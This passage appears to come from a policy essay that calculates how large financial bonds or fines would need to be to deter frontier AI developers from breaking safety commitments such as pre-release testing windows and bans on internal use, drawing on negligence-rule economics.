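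A developer might still accept a bond in exchange for certainty about when it can sell its model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A developer facing that uncertainty might agree to a six-week test and a bond in return for a fixed date. Without such a trade, or a promise from its rivals to post bonds too, a developer will probably post a large bond only if the law requires it.

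### Three gains and three bonds

The size of the bond depends mostly on how long the benefits of a breach last. The table below compares three cases.

In the first, an early release brings the ordinary commercial gain of $500 million.

In the second, it wins a lasting share of the market. Suppose it raises sales by 5 percent, as in the middle commercial estimate, but the new customers stay for five years instead of leaving within months. The extra sales are $64.5 million a week, or about $3.4 billion a year, which at a 42 percent margin yields $1.4 billion of profit a year. Five years of that profit, discounted at 10 percent, is worth $5.4 billion today. If the customers never left, the profit would be worth $14 billion.

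In the third case, the breach raises the chance of a lasting lead by one percentage point. By Gan's odds, this takes about two and a half weeks of extra research, so the gain is more likely to come from breaking a ban on internal use than from an early release. The prize is again $1.5 trillion, which happens to be what all of Anthropic was worth at its offering price, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

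| What the breach brings | Gain (G) | Smallest bond at p = 0.8 | Bond doubled for error | Yearly cost at 6 percent | Share of Anthropic's $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial gain | $500 million | $625 million | $1.25 billion | $75 million | 1% |
| Market share for five years | $5.4 billion | $6.7 billion | $13.4 billion | $800 million | 9% |
| One more percentage point of a lasting lead | $15 billion | $18.8 billion | $37.5 billion | $2.3 billion | 25% |

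If p is 0.5, every bond in the table is 1.6 times as large as at 0.8. The doubled bond in the last row comes to $60 billion, which Anthropic could still post. With $20 billion, OpenAI could cover the bonds in the first two rows if p is 0.8, but would fall slightly short of the second if p is 0.5.

### Where the money runs out

Let K be a developer's posting capacity. As before, w is the amount by which a breach raises its chance of winning, and D is the value of winning instead of losing. Ignoring the ordinary commercial gain, the smallest bond is w × D / p. The developer can post it only if

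w × D / p ≤ K

so the largest increase in its chance of winning that it can cover is

w = p × K / D

With D at $1.5 trillion and p at 0.5, each percentage point requires a bond of $30 billion. The cash Anthropic held in June would have covered just over four points. All the cash it had after the offering would cover just over eight. Its estimated capacity of $150 billion would cover five.

Gan's odds convert these points into weeks of lost research. The last column allows for doubling the bond.

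| Chance of forfeiture (p) | Points covered by $150 billion | Longest research delay covered | Longest delay with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 19 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 weeks | 9 days |

Anthropic could therefore back a promise to stop using a new model for six weeks if inspectors had about an even chance of catching a breach and enforcing the forfeiture. It could not back a promise to pause research for a year. By the same odds, a year is worth about 22 percentage points, and even at a p of 0.8 the bond would be more than $400 billion before any margin, which is more cash than any private company holds.

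These limits depend heavily on the prize. If winning were worth $300 billion more than losing, $150 billion would cover five times as many percentage points. If it were worth $15 trillion more, which people who expect AI to transform the economy might think low, the same money would cover a tenth as many, or half a percentage point at a p of 0.5.

### Paying later out of the winnings

One objection is that the law could collect the penalty after a breach instead of requiring escrow, because a developer that breaks its promise and wins a $1.5 trillion prize will have plenty of money.

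The arithmetic favours this reply. Suppose a developer has a one-in-three chance of winning if it complies. If it breaches and wins, it pays a penalty F with probability p. If it breaches and loses, it pays nothing. The penalty deters a breach if

p × (1/3 + w) × F ≥ w × D

With a p of 0.8, F for one percentage point is about $55 billion, less than 3 percent of the value of a winning company worth $2 trillion. For 15 points, F is about $580 billion, which the company could also pay, at least on paper. A posted bond for 15 points would be $281 billion, more than Anthropic could post.

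But part of the gain may be impossible to seize. A founder who values influence over AI keeps that influence after the company pays a fine. Early shareholders may have sold their shares at a high price by then, and the law can't easily take the money back from them. Most of a winner's value would also lie in future profits, so the company would have to sell shares or hand them over to pay quickly. Anthropic raised $118 billion in November by selling about 8 percent of itself. It could probably raise $55 billion the same way. Raising $580 billion would be far harder, especially for a company that a panel had just found in breach of a safety commitment.

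The winner may also be too powerful to punish. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale were its suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC, and some of them are also counting on its computing contracts. They would all have reason to oppose a penalty that threatened its solvency. A government that had come to depend on Anthropic's models for defence or research might oppose it too.

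If the chance of collecting from a winner fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the penalty for a gain of one percentage point would have to rise from $55 billion to about $440 billion. If the chance fell below about 2 percent, the penalty would exceed the $2 trillion the company was worth. For a 15-point gain, the penalty would exceed the company's value once the chance fell below 23 percent. Later payment is therefore a fairly reliable deterrent for small gains in the race, but it is less reliable for the large gains that a posted bond can't cover.

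A catastrophe could also come before the payment. If it destroys the company before its owners have profited from the breach, the gain disappears along with the penalty, and the incentive is much the same as before. But if the owners have profited for several years first, they keep the money they have taken out and the company never pays. A smaller disaster can have the same effect, because a company that already owes its victims more than it owns has nothing left for a penalty. With a posted bond, the panel rules within 40 days of the alleged release, probably long before any of this has happened.

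Later payment is therefore a reasonable way to cover the part of the bond that a developer can't post. The panel should still decide promptly whether there was a breach and record any debt, so that only collection has to wait. It is much easier to rule that a company is in breach before it dominates its industry.

### Fines under current law

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, but their fines are far smaller than these bonds. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is one five-thousandth of the $5.1 billion bond. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if Illinois could charge ten times New York's higher figure, the three states together could collect at most $34 million for a single breach, which is 7 percent of the ordinary commercial gain from releasing six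 weeks early.

A state that tried to count one early release as several violations would need hundreds of them to reach $500 million, and thousands to reach the amount of the bond. Fines this small suit only minor lapses, such as a late report.

The European Union's AI Act is much tougher. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue. The middle estimate of the commercial gain was two days' revenue, so the maximum fine would be more than five times the gain for a company with stable sales.

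The maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's revenue, and Anthropic's revenue is growing quickly. It was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Parekh, so a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most $138 million. Revenue in 2026 will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. A fine imposed in 2027 for the same breach could then reach $1.5 billion, about eleven times as much.

A $1.5 billion fine paid three years later is worth about $1.1 billion today. With p at 0.8, the expected cost to the developer is about $900 million. That is more than the $500 million commercial gain but less than half of the $2 billion gain that includes the lasting lead. A p of 0.8 is also optimistic here, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't prescribe a six-week test. The Commission would therefore have to prove something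 less definite than a release before day 42. It would also have to impose the maximum fine, which regulators seldom do.

Europe's fines could replace a bond sized to the ordinary commercial gain from breach if the law contained a promise precise enough to enforce. To cover a larger gain, legislators would have to raise the maximum fine several times over or require developers to post money in advance.

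### When the bond is too large

A six-week ban on internal use is the hardest case so far. A developer would gain about $35 billion by breaking it. With p at 0.33, the smallest bond is $106 billion, and the margin doubles it to $212 billion, well above Anthropic's $150 billion. A regulator has four ways to reduce the required bond.

The most attractive option is to raise p. ARI wants government examiners to inspect each large developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the biggest banks, and to cover internal use as well as public releases. If this raised p to 0.8, the bond with its margin would fall to $88 billion, saving the developer more than $800 million in financing over six weeks.

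Inspection can also reduce the gain. If examiners find the breach after a week and have the power to stop it, the developer gets one extra week of research instead of six. Its gain falls to about $6 billion, and the bond, including the margin, falls to about $15 billion. ARI's blueprint includes emergency orders that take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. But a court would uphold an order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A regulator would need a more modest power to stop a plain breach of a bonded promise.

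A second way is to shorten the promise. Three weeks without internal use would be worth about $18 billion to the developer. Even at a p of 0.33, the bond with its margin would be $108 billion, which Anthropic could post. But an evaluator might need the full six weeks, and halving the test halves the bond even if the second half would have found the only serious problem.

The third option is to require bonds from all the rivals. This reduces the bond only for a firm that fears its rivals, but it makes every developer more likely to accept a large one. ARI would apply its rules to developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer just above those thresholds could not raise $5.1 billion, so a common rule would need to set how the bond is calculated and let the amount vary by developer.

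The fourth is to replace the ban on internal use with a less demanding condition. The regulator could let the developer use the model as long as the evaluator can see what the model is doing and the model doesn't help train a successor. Suppose this slows the developer's research by only three days. The developer would then gain about $2.5 billion by breaking the condition, and even at a p of 0.33 the bond with its margin would be about $15 billion.

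The cheaper procedure probably prevents less harm. Whether it is still an improvement depends on what the developer would do under the stricter one.

### A weaker rule that a poor company will follow

*Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) shows that lowering a standard of care can make a judgment-proof company more careful. In the model, the company is subject to a negligence rule, so it pays for an accident only if its care fell below the legal standard.

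In one of their examples, with dollar amounts filled in, an accident would do $100 million of harm and the company has $10 million. Without any precautions an accident is certain, and each halving of its probability costs the company about $690,000. This simple version assumes that spending on care doesn't reduce what a court can take.

1. The ideal is to reduce the chance of an accident to 1 percent, which costs $4.6 million. Halving it again would cost $690,000 and prevent only $500,000 of expected harm.
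2. A company that ignores the standard considers only its own $10 million. It stops at a 10 percent chance, which costs it $2.3 million in care and $1 million in expected losses, or $3.3 million altogether.
3. If the law requires 1 percent, the company compares $4.6 million for complying with $3.3 million for ignoring the law. It ignores the law, and the chance of an accident is 10 percent.
4. If the law requires only 3.7 percent, complying costs $3.3 million. The company is now willing to comply, and the chance of an accident falls by almost two-thirds.

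If the standard were any stricter than 3.7 percent, the company would return to a 10 percent risk. The 3.7 percent standard leaves $3.7 million of expected harm, compared with $1 million under the ideal standard of 1 percent. But the company would choose to meet the ideal standard only if it had assets of about $37 million, which it does not. Shavell identified this kind of threshold.

In Ganuza and Gomez's example, the company pays only after an accident. A bond that the company loses for breaching the standard, even if no accident occurs, changes the result because it makes ignoring the standard more expensive. The table below adds such a bond to the example, with p at 0.8. The company posts the bond out of its $10 million and gets it back if it complies.

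| Rule | What the company spends on care | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent standard, no bond | $2.3 million | 10% |
| 3.7 percent standard, no bond | $3.3 million | 3.7% |
| 1.8 percent standard, $1 million bond | $4.0 million | 1.8% |
| 1 percent standard, $1.83 million bond | $4.6 million | 1% |

A bond of less than a fifth of its assets is enough for the company to meet the ideal standard. A regulator should therefore try a bond before weakening the rule, and if the company can't post a large enough bond, weaken the rule only as much as the shortfall requires.

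Suppose a full ban on internal use would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.5 percentage points, and supervised use would cut it by 0.3 points. If the developer can't post a bond large enough to make the ban credible, it will break the ban, which will then prevent no harm. Supervised use would prevent $3 billion of expected harm, $2 billion less than the ban would if the developer obeyed it. These percentages are invented, and a regulator would need evidence from the evaluators about how much of the ban's protection supervised use keeps. If supervision turned out to be nearly useless, it would be better to forbid the developer from training the model until it found a guarantor.

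Ganuza and Gomez also consider a single standard for a whole population of companies, and find that, under fairly common conditions, it should be higher when the companies are wealthier. That makes sense if the size of an accident doesn't depend on who causes it and each company's wealth is fixed. In a frontier race, it would reward developers for having less money. A rich developer could face a lower standard by releasing its models through a subsidiary with little money, unless the regulator insisted on a guarantee from the parent. A developer running out of cash would qualify for a lower standard just as it became desperate to release something. The regulator should therefore set the procedure by how dangerous the model is, and make concessions to a developer's finances only when a guarantor, better inspection and a shorter promise have all failed to close the gap.
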